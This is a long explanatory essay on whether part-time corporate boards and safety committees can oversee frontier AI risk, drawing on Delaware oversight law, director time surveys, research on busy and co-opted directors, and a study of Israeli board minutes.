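# Can part-time corporate boards oversee frontier AI risk?

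## What part-time boards do, and the dispute over AI risk

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company. Shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business from day to day. At most large American companies, the majority are non-executive directors, who hold no job in the company's management and usually have other work. They learn about the company mainly from papers and presentations that its managers prepare.

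The United States government and the largest AI developers now give part-time boards a role in controlling the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary framework of internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to designate an independent board committee, which receives reports from an internal oversight team and an external auditor or evaluator and must ensure that managers fix the problems those reports identify. In practice, such a committee consists of non-executive directors, and people who study boards disagree about how much these directors can do.

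### Who directors are and what they decide

OpenAI and Anthropic, like many large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware. Both are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts the business and affairs of every corporation under the direction of its board, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors and, in most cases, can remove them by majority vote without giving a reason.

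A charter can also give one class of shares its own right to elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. Shareholders can therefore own most of a company without controlling its board. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, but an independent trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, had the power to appoint a majority of directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

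A board makes few decisions itself. William Allen, then the chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, listed what the law requires directors to authorise: mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, the appointment and pay of the chief executive, and matters of similar weight. His list appears in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), the ruling that also defined directors' duty to monitor. Officers and employees decide nearly everything else. Nothing on the list plainly covers training or releasing an AI model, so at a frontier developer such a decision may go to the directors only if the company's own rules require it. Those rules are usually in a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides.

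Much of a board's detailed work happens in committees, small groups of directors that each handle one area, such as audit or safety. A board may give a committee almost all of its authority, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching guide to the Delaware statute. The exceptions are narrow. For instance, a committee cannot change the bylaws or approve on the board's behalf a matter that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote. A safety committee can therefore have the power to stop something, if the board has granted that power in writing.

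Section 141 requires a director to be a natural person. It sets no minimum hours, number of meetings or expertise, though a company may add its own qualifications. Under the default rules, a majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so on a board of eight, five directors can meet and three of them can bind the board. The argument for filling most seats with outsiders is that they are more independent. An employee whose pay and prospects depend on the chief executive is badly placed to judge that person, and even worse placed to dismiss them. For this reason, American stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. The drawback is that these directors know less about the company than the people they supervise.

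### The duty of oversight

Caremark was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Federal law forbade it to pay for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients. According to federal indictments, it did so anyway, under contracts that described the money as research grants or consulting fees. The company pleaded guilty to one felony, mail fraud, and paid about $250 million to government bodies and private insurers. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, arguing that they should have known about the referral payments and stepped in.

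An older Delaware Supreme Court ruling, *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), favoured the directors. It held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. Allen read that case narrowly. In his view, directors must try in good faith to assure themselves that the company has a reporting system that gives them timely and accurate information about its business and its legal compliance. Lawyers call this the duty of oversight, or the Caremark duty. Allen left the system's level of detail to the directors' judgement and accepted that no system would catch everything.

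The duty is broad, but directors are seldom held liable for breaching it. Allen wrote that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as an "utter failure to attempt" to put a reasonable reporting system in place, would show the lack of good faith that liability requires. He conceded that the bar was high but argued that a lower one would discourage qualified people from serving. He found essentially no evidence against the Caremark directors and approved a settlement consisting of modest changes in company practice and lawyers' fees.

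Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in a case that shows how little the test measures the quality of oversight. AmSouth, a bank, paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions connected with a Ponzi scheme. Federal regulators concluded that its anti-money-laundering programme lacked adequate board oversight, and the lower court accepted that ineffective internal controls had kept information from reaching the board. Seven of the eight current directors had never worked for the bank. The directors still won. A compliance officer, supported by a compliance department of nineteen people, had briefed them every year, and the audit committee had reviewed the programme each quarter. *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006) held that directors are liable only if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls,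 or set them up and then consciously failed to monitor them. In either case a plaintiff must also show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty.

Judges show similar restraint towards decisions that a board does take. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes the business judgment rule as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. Allen wrote that even a decision a judge considers stupid or egregious brings no liability if the directors reached it by a rational process or in a good-faith effort to serve the company. He did not trust judges and juries to second-guess business decisions. A ruling in the directors' favour therefore means that nobody proved that they acted in bad faith, and the court did not have to decide whether they oversaw the company well.

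Courts have become more receptive to such claims in the past few years, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*. Judges let suits proceed over contaminated ice cream in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) and over aircraft safety at Boeing (2021). Directors have less guidance on AI than on audits. A listed company must have an audit committee of independent directors with a written charter, and a board that complies can be fairly confident it has met the minimum requirements. Lawyers writing on Mondaq find no comparable baseline for AI, because regulation is fragmented and lags behind the technology.

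### What frontier AI asks of an overseer

Evidence about a frontier model is uncertain, can arrive after harm has begun, and comes largely from the company that built the model. Developers estimate what a model can do by setting it tasks, and a model that fails a dangerous task may have failed only because the testers prompted it badly. Forecasts are even less certain. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September 2026 to serve on its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety and can halt a model release. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the full automation of AI research anywhere from several months to several years away. Harm can also begin before release. The White House accord, as Business Standard describes it, asks companies to monitor models during training as well as deployment,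 and to make sure that they do not break into technical systems. A committee that meets only to approve releases would meet too late to stop a break-in during training. Business Standard also notes that developers conduct much of their own safety testing, which can leave a company as the main assessor of its own technology. The accord brings in outside evaluators but does not appoint a common auditor or set a single method.

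### The sceptical argument and the process view

Sceptics of part-time boards start from those conditions and reason roughly as follows.

1. Overseeing a frontier developer takes more hours than people with other jobs can give it.
2. Judging whether a model is dangerous takes technical knowledge that few directors have.
3. Directors depend for their information on the managers they are supposed to check, and those managers choose what to report and how to frame it.
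4. Developers train, test and release models faster than boards ordinarily meet.
5. Part-time directors therefore cannot judge the risks of frontier AI, and their approval adds little to management's own decision.

Each premise could fail without the others failing. A company could pay directors to work more hours, recruit specialists, and make up for the board's slow calendar with standing rules for when staff must stop. Dependence on management for information is harder to fix, because even a full-time expert director has to get the facts from somebody.

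The conclusion also assumes that a board's job is to judge the risks itself, which defenders of part-time boards deny. They say the job is process oversight, which means checking that the company finds its risks, that staff report them, and that accountable people act on them. A director would ask who tested the model, whether the testers could say no, what they found, and what happened to the last warning. Asking these questions takes persistence more than a background in machine learning. This view has old roots in the law. Allen quoted an earlier judge, Learned Hand, who wrote that "directors are not specialists like lawyers or doctors", and the duty that Allen himself framed concerns the flow of information.

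In *Board Oversight of AI*, Gesser, Juergens and Regner, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, apply this thinking to AI and doubt that most boards need an AI expert. Few people combine deep knowledge of AI with the other qualities a public company wants in a director, and many of those people have investments or commercial ties in the industry. If a board appoints an expert, the other directors may defer to that person, challenge managers less and stop learning about AI. Boards can instead rely on regular reports from management and on outside advisers, and Delaware law protects directors who do so in good faith.

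By contrast, the lawyers on Mondaq suggest that boards consider making AI experience a criterion for at least one member of the relevant committee. Gesser and colleagues partly agree, since they allow that a very small share of companies depend on AI so heavily that they need an expert director. A frontier developer surely belongs to that share. Christiano's appointment fits both accounts. He describes the SSC's role as overseeing risk management, which emphasises process, but he also says that he hopes to contribute expertise, which concedes something to the sceptics.

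The process view is weakest on the information directors receive. A director who cannot judge the technology has to infer from reports and procedures that the process works, and it can seem to work even when the most important fact never reaches the board. AmSouth's board had a compliance officer, a compliance department and quarterly reviews, yet it did not learn of the bank's compliance failures. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a layperson can tell if a safety process actually works.

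The sceptics' case grows stronger if companies do worse when their directors are short of time, or if boards with respectable reporting systems still missed or misread a danger. It would be stronger still if boards that gained hours or specialists then caught problems that their predecessors had let through. The process view needs evidence that lay directors have noticed an unanswered warning, made managers answer it and prevented harm without settling the technical question. Some failures also support it because they trace back to a gap any attentive person could have found, such as a safety officer with no way to reach the board. A disaster at a company with a sound process that staff followed would count heavily against the process view.

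The record overrepresents board failures, though, because investigators and plaintiffs document disasters at length, while a board that talks a chief executive out of a bad decision leaves little public trace. Even a long series of failures therefore cannot show how often part-time boards fail.

### A test for meaningful oversight

The legal standard is too low to settle the dispute, since AmSouth's directors met it even though they missed the bank's problems. Under a more demanding definition, oversight is meaningful only when the board learns of a serious problem in time, understands it well enough to act, and can change the outcome.

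"In time" means before the event that does the damage. For a defect that hurts only customers, that is before launch. For a model that could attack outside systems during testing, the board, or someone following rules the board has set, must act before the test. AmSouth's directors did not act in time, regardless of the quality of their meetings.

To understand a problem well enough to act, a director must be able to tell whether it can wait, and to choose when people who understand the technology disagree. This is a modest requirement, since it does not include being able to repeat an evaluation. Caremark's directors are a borderline case. They knew about the contracts with doctors, and their advisers had told them that the practices were contestable but lawful, but they did not foresee what those practices would cost. Better-informed directors might have pressed harder, but the law did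 not require Chancellor Allen to decide whether they would have.

A board's power to change the outcome includes formal authority, such as the right to block a release or dismiss the chief executive, and the ability to keep its decision from being reversed. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later, as Stokel-Walker recounts, a revolt by employees and pressure from investors had brought him back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving.

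## How many hours directors have, and what busy directors cost

The sceptics' first premise, that outside directors lack the hours, is the easiest to quantify. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) reports that independent directors in the United States spent more than 300 hours on board work in 2025, or about six hours a week, up from less than 250 hours a year a decade earlier. In *Time Commitment*, by the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder, most respondents estimated that one directorship takes 20 to 40 days a year, or 160 to 320 hours at eight hours a day. Chairs need 40 to 60 days.

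Directors report these hours themselves, and their answers vary between surveys. Spencer Stuart (2024), another firm that recruits directors, found an average of 242 hours a year at public companies and 148 at private ones. An undated and apparently earlier edition of the survey put the public-company average at 321. If it was earlier, the average fell by about a quarter even though 70% of the 2024 respondents said their hours had increased. The most likely explanation is that different people answered each survey. Directors also have an obvious reason to overestimate their hours, which is to see themselves as diligent.

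Meetings are easier to count, because companies disclose them. Spencer Stuart (2025) reviewed filings from 488 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and found that their boards met 7.1 times a year on average, down from 8.1 in 2015. About a third met five times or fewer. Audit committees met 8.1 times, pay committees 5.6 and nominating committees 4.7. The average independent director sat on 2.1 public company boards.

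### A time budget for one director

The time a director can spend on AI risk is whatever remains of the 300 hours after the board's other work. The budget below is for an independent director of a large listed company who sits on the audit committee and one other. Two committees is typical. Spencer Stuart reports averages of 4.1 standing committees and 9.2 independent directors per board, so with a little over four members per committee, each director sits on just under two on average.

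| Work | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Audit committee: accounts, auditors, financial controls | 6 hours a month | 72 |
| Pay committee | 3 hours a month | 36 |
| Full board: strategy, results, budgets, deals | 7 meetings, 12 hours each including reading | 84 |
| Travel | 4 trips of 8 hours | 32 |
| Chief executive succession | 10 hours | 10 |
| Training, board evaluation, calls between meetings | 20 hours | 20 |
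| **Total** | | **254** |
| **Left for AI risk, out of 300** | | **46** |

Some of these entries are based on evidence. In the undated survey, 43% of public company directors spent six or more hours a month on audit work. The succession figure comes from Spencer Stuart, which found that 69% of nominating committee chairs spend ten hours or less a year on succession, although choosing the chief executive is one of the few decisions a board makes itself. The hours for the pay committee, each board meeting, travel and the last line are guesses. The budget also assumes that the 300 hours refer to one board, that directors counted their travel, and that the full board spends its meetings entirely on other business.

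This leaves 46 hours a year for AI risk, or a little under four hours a month. The least certain input is the total number of hours a director has. If it is 321, 67 hours remain for AI risk. If it is 242, the other duties alone exceed that total by 12 hours, and the director has to skimp on something. Even with 46 hours, one week of full-time work on an incident would use up nearly the whole year's allowance.

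Changing the director's duties matters more than any of this. If the same person leaves the audit committee and joins a safety committee, the 72 hours spent on audit go to safety instead, raising the time available for it to 118 hours a year, or close to ten a month. That would cover a three-hour meeting each month, plus nearly seven hours of reading and conversations with staff. This looks workable, if tight, for process oversight. But it is about 6% of a full-time working year, and nobody could form an independent view of the technical evidence on a frontier model in that time, least of all someone who has to learn the field first. The sceptics' premise therefore holds for ordinary board members but is much less secure for a safety committee member who has few other duties.

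Companies could pay directors to work more hours, but NACD warns that directors' time cannot keep growing without raising questions about their independence. Directors at S&P 500 companies already earn an average of $336,352 a year, according to Spencer Stuart. A director who worked half the week for a company, and was paid accordingly, would have more to lose by annoying its managers.

Directors who come from other large companies also bring little practice in this kind of oversight. According to Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk*, nearly one in three directors in a McKinsey survey said AI was not on their board's agenda, and NACD found that 6% of boards had a committee dedicated to it. Where boards do discuss AI, they mostly discuss the risks of using it. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 directors, 69% chose cybersecurity,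 data privacy or intellectual property among the AI risks that worried them most, and 44% chose heavy investment without clear returns. Those are sensible worries for a bank or a retailer, but an AI developer's directors have to think about what the model itself might do.

### Do busy directors do worse?

If directors' time matters, companies whose directors have less of it should do worse. Researchers usually call a director busy if they hold three or more board seats. According to Spencer Stuart, about 27% of independent directors at S&P 500 companies now hold that many.

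The early evidence was reassuring. Stephen Ferris, Murali Jagannathan and Adam Pritchard (2003), in *Too Busy to Mind the Business?*, studied the directors of more than 3,000 American companies with at least $100 million in assets in 1995. Directors with several board seats did not avoid committee work, and their companies were no more likely to face lawsuits for securities fraud. Ferris and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support limits on the number of seats a director can hold. They also found that directors of companies that performed well later gained more seats. This complicates comparisons between busy directors and others, because better directors may be offered more seats.

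Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani (2006) reached the opposite conclusion in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* They studied 508 large industrial companies between 1989 and 1995, counting a board as busy when most of its outside directors held three or more seats. Companies with busy boards had a ratio of market value to book value about 4% lower than the others, and weaker profits. Busy boards were also less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. They did no better on this measure than boards dominated by the company's own managers, even though independence is the main argument for having outside directors.

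The two papers conflict less than they appear to. A board may function well with one or two overcommitted members if others take on their work, but badly when most members are overcommitted. On a safety committee of three or four people, two overcommitted members could be enough to cause problems.

Neither paper shows that busyness causes anything. Struggling companies might be able to recruit only overcommitted directors, or good companies might attract the most sought-after ones. Later researchers looked for events that changed a director's workload for reasons unrelated to the company under study.

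*Distracted Directors*, by Antonio Falato, Dalida Kadyrzhanova and Ugur Lel (2014), used directors' deaths to study what happens when their surviving colleagues get busier. When a director of company A dies, a colleague who also sits on company B's board may inherit committee work at A and have less time for B. Falato and colleagues found that B's share price fell on such news, although nothing had happened at B. Shares did not fall this way at companies linked to A through directors whose committee work did not increase. The drop was larger when the surviving director was already busy or held an important position on B's board. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors could be wrong about what a director's attention is worth.

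Roie Hauser (2018) examined the reverse case, in which directors lose a seat, in *Busy Directors and Firm Performance*. When one company buys another, the target's board usually disappears, leaving its members with one fewer seat. Hauser found that at the other companies where these people were directors, profitability and market value relative to book value rose, and the directors became more likely to join committees. The improvement appeared in the companies' accounts as well as their share prices, and the extra committee work may help explain it.

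*How Valuable Are Independent Directors?* (2019), by Ronald Masulis and Emma Jincheng Zhang, is the most useful of these papers for AI developers because it covers demands on a director's time other than board seats. Masulis and Zhang tracked events such as a director's illness or upheaval at the director's main employer. In a typical year, about a fifth of independent directors were seriously distracted, and they attended fewer meetings and resigned more often. Companies with more of these directors lost value, made worse acquisitions and produced less reliable accounts. The effects were stronger where the distracted director was central to monitoring.

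Evidence from three different sources of variation indicates that directors' time matters, which supports the sceptics on this point. But the same findings weaken their broader position, because if part-time directors merely approved whatever managers proposed, a distracted director would not harm the company.

### Which kind of company is an AI developer?

Busy directors can be useful to young companies. Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Anahit Mkrtchyan found in *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (2013) that busy boards were common among newly listed companies and were associated with higher company value. These companies have little experience of public markets, and a director with several seats brings contacts and advice they cannot get elsewhere. The benefit shrank as companies became established and was smallest among the largest ones, which need monitoring more than advice.

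Closer monitoring can also harm a company. Olubunmi Faleye, Rani Hoitash and Udi Hoitash (2011), in *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring*, studied boards where most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main monitoring committees (audit, pay and nominations). These boards were quicker to dismiss chief executives who performed poorly, paid chief executives less excess compensation and allowed less manipulation of earnings. But their companies made worse acquisitions and innovated less. On balance, company value suffered, particularly where operations were complex or the company's value depended heavily on innovation.

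Field and colleagues credit busy directors with good advice but accept that they may be weaker monitors, and members of a safety committee are there to monitor. A well-connected, busy director could still help a frontier developer find customers, capital and computing power. Frontier developers resemble the companies discussed in both papers in some ways, since they depend on innovation and one of them, Anthropic, is newly listed. But in size and in the harm it could do, a frontier developer is much closer to the established companies, where the benefit of busy directors is smallest.

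The findings of Faleye and colleagues are harder to dismiss, but they measure cost as value lost to shareholders. A safety committee that delays a dangerous model may reduce innovation and company value in the way they describe, and the directors of a public benefit corporation can be entitled to accept that loss. Still, the directors who monitored more also advised less well, as one would expect if their hours were fixed. A small board that gives its safety work to directors who already run the audit and pay committees should expect one of those jobs to suffer.

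### Rare disasters

None of these papers measures whether directors prevent rare disasters, which is what matters most for frontier AI. The closest outcomes they measure are fraud lawsuits and unreliable accounts, and the evidence on those is split. Ferris and colleagues found no link between busyness and fraud suits, while Masulis and Zhang found less reliable accounts at companies with distracted directors. Both problems are also far more common than the AI disasters people worry about.

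Larger samples of the same kind would hardly help. Suppose that attentive boards halve the yearly chance of a disaster, from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. In 3,000 company-years, split equally between busy and attentive boards, we would expect three disasters under busy boards and one or two under attentive ones. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size, so a study could easily fail to detect that the risk had halved. Frontier developers provide far fewer company-years than that, because there are only a handful of them and they have existed for only a few years.

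Share prices also leave out harm to other people beyond what the company might have to pay for, because shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. A director's attention might therefore matter much more to everyone else than to investors. It might also make no difference to either group, if more reading would not have revealed the danger. The evidence that distraction weakens ordinary monitoring makes it reasonable to expect some effect on safety too, but doesn't show how large that effect is.

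### Limits on board seats

The usual remedy for overcommitment is to limit how many boards a director can sit on. The best-known limits come from proxy advisers, firms that advise shareholders how to vote. In its 2025 guidelines for American companies, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) opposed directors who sat on more than five public company boards, and chief executives of public companies who sat on more than two besides their own. Glass Lewis also set a limit of five for most directors but allowed a serving executive only one outside board. The advisers' influence may be waning. A&O Shearman's *Corporate Governance & Executive Compensation Survey* (2026) describes them as facing "mounting challenges", and Glass Lewis has said that it will stop issuing a standard set of voting recommendations in 2027.

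Spencer Stuart found no independent S&P 500 director with five public seats in 2025, down from 20 the year before, so the five-seat limit now constrains no outside directors at the largest companies. Companies' own rules are stricter. About eight in ten boards cap the seats of all their directors, most often at three besides their own. Richard Fields of the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds says in Sustainability HQ's *At Big Companies, Board Diversity Disclosure Falls by Over 30%* that financial companies, utilities and materials producers often set lower caps because overseeing them takes more work. European Union law also limits how many seats directors of significant banks may hold. The same reasoning would favor a strict limit for directors of frontier AI developers.

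A cap on public seats still leaves out much of a director's other work, including work for private companies and charities. It usually leaves out a full-time job too, unless the director is an executive of a public company. About half of S&P 500 boards set a separate limit for directors who work full-time, generally one or two other seats. The usual definition of a busy director includes a retired director with four seats, who at 300 hours per seat spends 1,200 hours a year on board work and has no other job. It doesn't include a sitting chief executive with one outside seat, such as the one who serves on a committee of Anthropic's board, even though that director has well over 2,000 hours of other work a year.

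## Do boards defer to chief executives? The evidence

A director can have plenty of time and still approve whatever the chief executive proposes. According to the theory of managerial hegemony, executives control most companies, and directors mostly ratify what executives have already decided. If the theory is right, giving a safety committee more hours would change little.

### From scattered shareholders to silent directors

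Research on whether boards defer to chief executives builds on *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. They observed that shares in the largest American companies had spread among so many small holders that often no owner had enough votes to choose the directors. The managers in office collected the small holders' votes and so, in effect, picked their own supervisors. Berle and Means inferred this from patterns of ownership and did not study boards at work.

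Myles Mace of Harvard Business School interviewed executives and directors for *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971). He found that directors advised the chief executive, imposed some discipline because he had to explain himself to them, and took charge in a crisis, but did not usually set strategy or ask searching questions. Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver surveyed and interviewed directors of large companies for *Pawns or Potentates* (1989). These directors knew that the law gave them power but lacked the time and information to use it, and unwritten rules discouraged them from criticising the chief executive openly in meetings.

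*What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) points out that interviews depend on what directors remember and will admit, and that directors may exaggerate their own contribution. That bias makes Mace's findings more striking, since his interviewees had reason to describe themselves as more active than they did.

### How a chief executive comes to dominate a board

A chief executive's influence over the board begins with appointments. As Coles, Daniel and Naveen note in *Co-opted Boards* (2014), chief executives at least approve the list of board candidates, and shareholders almost always elect everyone on it. American stock exchanges changed their listing rules after 2002 to reduce the chief executive's direct role in nominations, but some influence remains.

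The chief executive also shapes the board's agenda and papers. If managers have already discarded the alternatives, directors can only approve or reject the remaining proposal, and they have to argue against it using figures that management chose. Because boards meet infrequently, a director with doubts has few chances to find out whether colleagues share them, particularly if the chief executive attends every meeting. Speaking up alone is also risky. In Vincent Warther's 1998 model, a director who criticises the chief executive may lose their seat, so directors avoid open dissent and nearly always vote together.

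*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models board appointments as a bargain between directors and the chief executive. The directors are initially unsure of the chief executive's ability and revise their estimate as results come in. If results are poor, a replacement looks attractive, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive or insist on independent new members. A chief executive with good results is probably better than any successor, and can use that advantage to bargain for friendlier directors. Those directors monitor less, which makes the chief executive's job even safer. In this model, monitoring can weaken without anyone being lazy or corrupt, because directors give up some independence to keep a chief executive they have good reason to value.

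The model implies that oversight weakens after a run of success. At an AI developer, directors can most easily see success in revenue and the performance of its AI systems. Rapid progress could therefore give the chief executive more bargaining power while making oversight more urgent.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

To test whether appointments matter, Coles and colleagues measured the share of directors who were "co-opted", meaning they joined the board after the chief executive took office. At companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American firms, this share averaged 47% from 1996 to 2010. About 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition, but half of them were also co-opted.

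The same study examined how strongly poor share returns predicted the chief executive's forced departure. An increase of one standard deviation in co-option, or about three more co-opted directors on a board of ten, weakened that link by almost two-thirds. The share of independent directors had no significant effect on the link. Companies with more co-opted boards also paid their chief executives more, without tying the pay more closely to results, and spent more on capital investment. Having more independent directors who joined before the chief executive was associated with tighter monitoring. This is a little surprising, because one might expect the people who hired a chief executive to defend their choice.

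The result may help explain why Hermalin and Weisbach's research review, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (2003), found no relationship between a board's composition and company performance, even though composition was correlated with decisions such as replacing the chief executive. Studies that treat all independent directors alike may be mixing effective monitors with people who owe the chief executive their seats.

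Companies rarely admit to firing anyone, so Coles and colleagues measured dismissals crudely, counting a departure as forced whenever the chief executive was under 60. Such departures occurred in 2.5% of company-years. This measure wrongly includes a 50-year-old who leaves for a better job and misses a 63-year-old whom the board pushed out. The study's evidence on cause and effect is better. After 2002, companies without a majority of independent directors had to recruit more of them. This rule was meant to strengthen boards, but it also added directors who had joined under the sitting chief executive. It therefore raised co-option for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's performance, and the results mostly held up in this test. The number of co-opted directors has risen since 2002, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025).

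Later researchers found both costs and benefits to co-opted boards. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* links them to a lower chance of adopting clawbacks, which are rules for recovering executives' pay. *The bright side of co-opted boards* links them to more innovation. The proposed explanation is that managers take more risks when a failed project will not end their careers. Investors may welcome more risk-taking, but a safety committee would want to know which risks managers plan to take.

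At a company whose founder still runs it, nearly every outside director counts as co-opted, because nearly all of them joined after the founder took charge. The measure uses when directors joined as a proxy for who chose them. It would therefore overstate the chief executive's influence over directors elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the trustees make their own choices.

### Tougher directors may hear less

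Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira explained in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) how appointing directors who owe the chief executive nothing, as these findings seem to support, could backfire. Boards both advise and monitor the chief executive, and both jobs depend on what the chief executive tells them. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also lets directors monitor more closely. Because an independent board monitors harder, the chief executive has more reason to withhold information from it. Shareholders can then be better off with a friendly board.

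Other theorists reach different conclusions by changing their assumptions about what directors can find out on their own. *Biased Boards* (2024), by Tim Baldenius, Xiaojing Meng and Lin Qiu on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a model in which an aggressive board works harder to gather information, while a friendly board communicates better with the chief executive. Shareholders should prefer a slightly friendly board if the chief executive is well informed, and a slightly antagonistic one otherwise. Martin Gregor and Beatrice Michaeli model a chief executive who wants to expand the company at shareholders' expense. Board Agenda reports that, in their model, friendly directors receive just enough detail to stop them investigating, and shareholders do best with as unfriendly a board as possible.

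These are mathematical models, and their predictions depend on their assumptions. For a frontier developer, the most important assumption is how much the chief executive knows. Before testing, nobody may know what a new AI model can do, and on Baldenius and colleagues' reasoning that favours a board inclined to investigate for itself. Part-time directors can do this only if it takes little time and effort. An outside evaluator who reports directly to the safety committee, as the White House accord envisages, would reduce the directors' work and leave the chief executive with less information to withhold.

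### What happened in eleven boardrooms

Researchers seldom see a board at work. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach obtained complete, uncensored minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake, including nine that were wholly state-owned. The minutes covered one year at each company between 2007 and 2009, and ran to 4,758 pages on 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings.

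Schwartz-Ziv divided the minutes into 2,459 items and coded each by hand. She recorded whether the item was a decision or an update, which of 23 topics it concerned, and whether the board saw at least two options, asked for more information or changed what management had proposed. For decisions, she also recorded whether the vote followed the chief executive's proposal and whether it was unanimous. She reviewed all the coding at least twice, but she was the only coder. The counts by topic add up to 1,422 decisions and 1,037 updates, although the working paper's text reverses the two numbers in one place.

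| What the board did | Average of the 11 companies | Lowest to highest company |
|---|---|---|
| Chose between two or more options (decisions) | 1.0% | 0% to 4.6% |
| Voted wholly or partly against the chief executive's proposal (decisions) | 2.5% | 0% to 7.9% |
| Split its vote (decisions) | 3.3% | 0% to 18.8% |
| Asked for more information or an update (all items) | 8.0% | 1.0% to 21.1% |
| Made a minor change to a proposal (all items) | 4.7% | 0% to 10.9% |
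| Took a major part in shaping what to do (all items) | 3.4% | 0% to 7.7% |

About a quarter of the decisions were formalities, such as approving the minutes of earlier meetings. Leaving them out raises the rate of disagreement with the chief executive only to about 3%. The rate on business questions was 1%, and two-thirds of business items reached directors as updates that required no decision. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive negotiated with candidates, picked one and informed the board. The board never formally approved the choice, though it approved the legal papers two meetings later. Another board spent two meetings discussing which employees should get company cars and wrote a new policy.

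Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach nonetheless call these boards "active monitors". In 63% of meetings, directors asked for more information, changed a proposal or voted at least partly against the chief executive. That is an easy threshold to meet, because a meeting covered about six items on average and doing one of these things on a single item was enough. More encouragingly, directors asked for more information on 26% of audit items, against 11% of all items. Audit resembles process oversight more than business strategy does, so directors were most inquisitive roughly where defenders of part-time boards would want them to be.

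These companies differ from American ones in ways that could affect the results in either direction. Directors earned only $185 to $350 a meeting, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect that better-paid directors would be more active. But government ministers appointed the directors, and the chief executive could not join the board, so the bargaining over seats that Hermalin and Weisbach describe cannot explain the near-total agreement. Taking appointments away from the chief executive evidently does not make directors vote against one, so Anthropic's trust may not be enough.

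### Are boards designed to fail?

Steven Boivie, Michael Bednar, Ruth Aguilera and Joel Andrus explain why boards can fail at oversight even without a domineering chief executive. Their review of earlier research, *Are boards designed to fail?* (2016), treats a board as a group that has to obtain, process and share information. Each step can fail because of the individual director, the board or the company. A director with another demanding job may not absorb the board papers, a large board may never pool what its members know, and a complex company can produce more information than any outsider could follow. IEDP's *Barriers to Corporate Governance* counts ten such barriers in their work. The four researchers conclude that effective monitoring by boards is implausible. In Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?*, Aguilera says she and her colleagues do not think directors are "naturally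 lazy, wicked or incompetent". On their account, the problem is structural, so better motives or more talent would not be enough to solve it.

The minutes offer some support for the idea that outside directors struggle to process the information they receive. Directors requested information, changed proposals and voted against the chief executive less often in meetings with a higher share of outsiders, and more often in meetings whose directors had more executive experience. Eleven companies are too few to establish either pattern.

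Two boards in the sample considered similar, expensive early retirement plans but handled them differently. At one company, a director asked about costs, the chief executive gave a single total without explaining the assumptions behind it, and the board approved the plan almost at once. At the other, the chief executive supplied detailed costs, but directors still wanted to know who would qualify and what skills the replacements would have. They approved the plan only at the next meeting, after getting answers. Both boards were part-time and depended on management, so structure alone cannot explain the difference.

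### Influence before the vote

Defenders of boards can also reply that votes don't show how much influence a board has, because chief executives drop or amend proposals they expect to lose, and directors raise objections before the vote. A powerful board and a powerless one could therefore both vote "yes" nearly every time.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that directors often disagreed during discussion, and that those in the minority in many cases voted with the majority anyway. A board's objections do not always change the outcome. Two boards, for example, wanted deep cuts in the annual budget. One made the chief executive draw up a new budget. The other passed the chief executive's budget after he said that he saw the board's interference as close to a vote of no confidence. A count of votes would show that the second board agreed, but not that it had objected and then given way.

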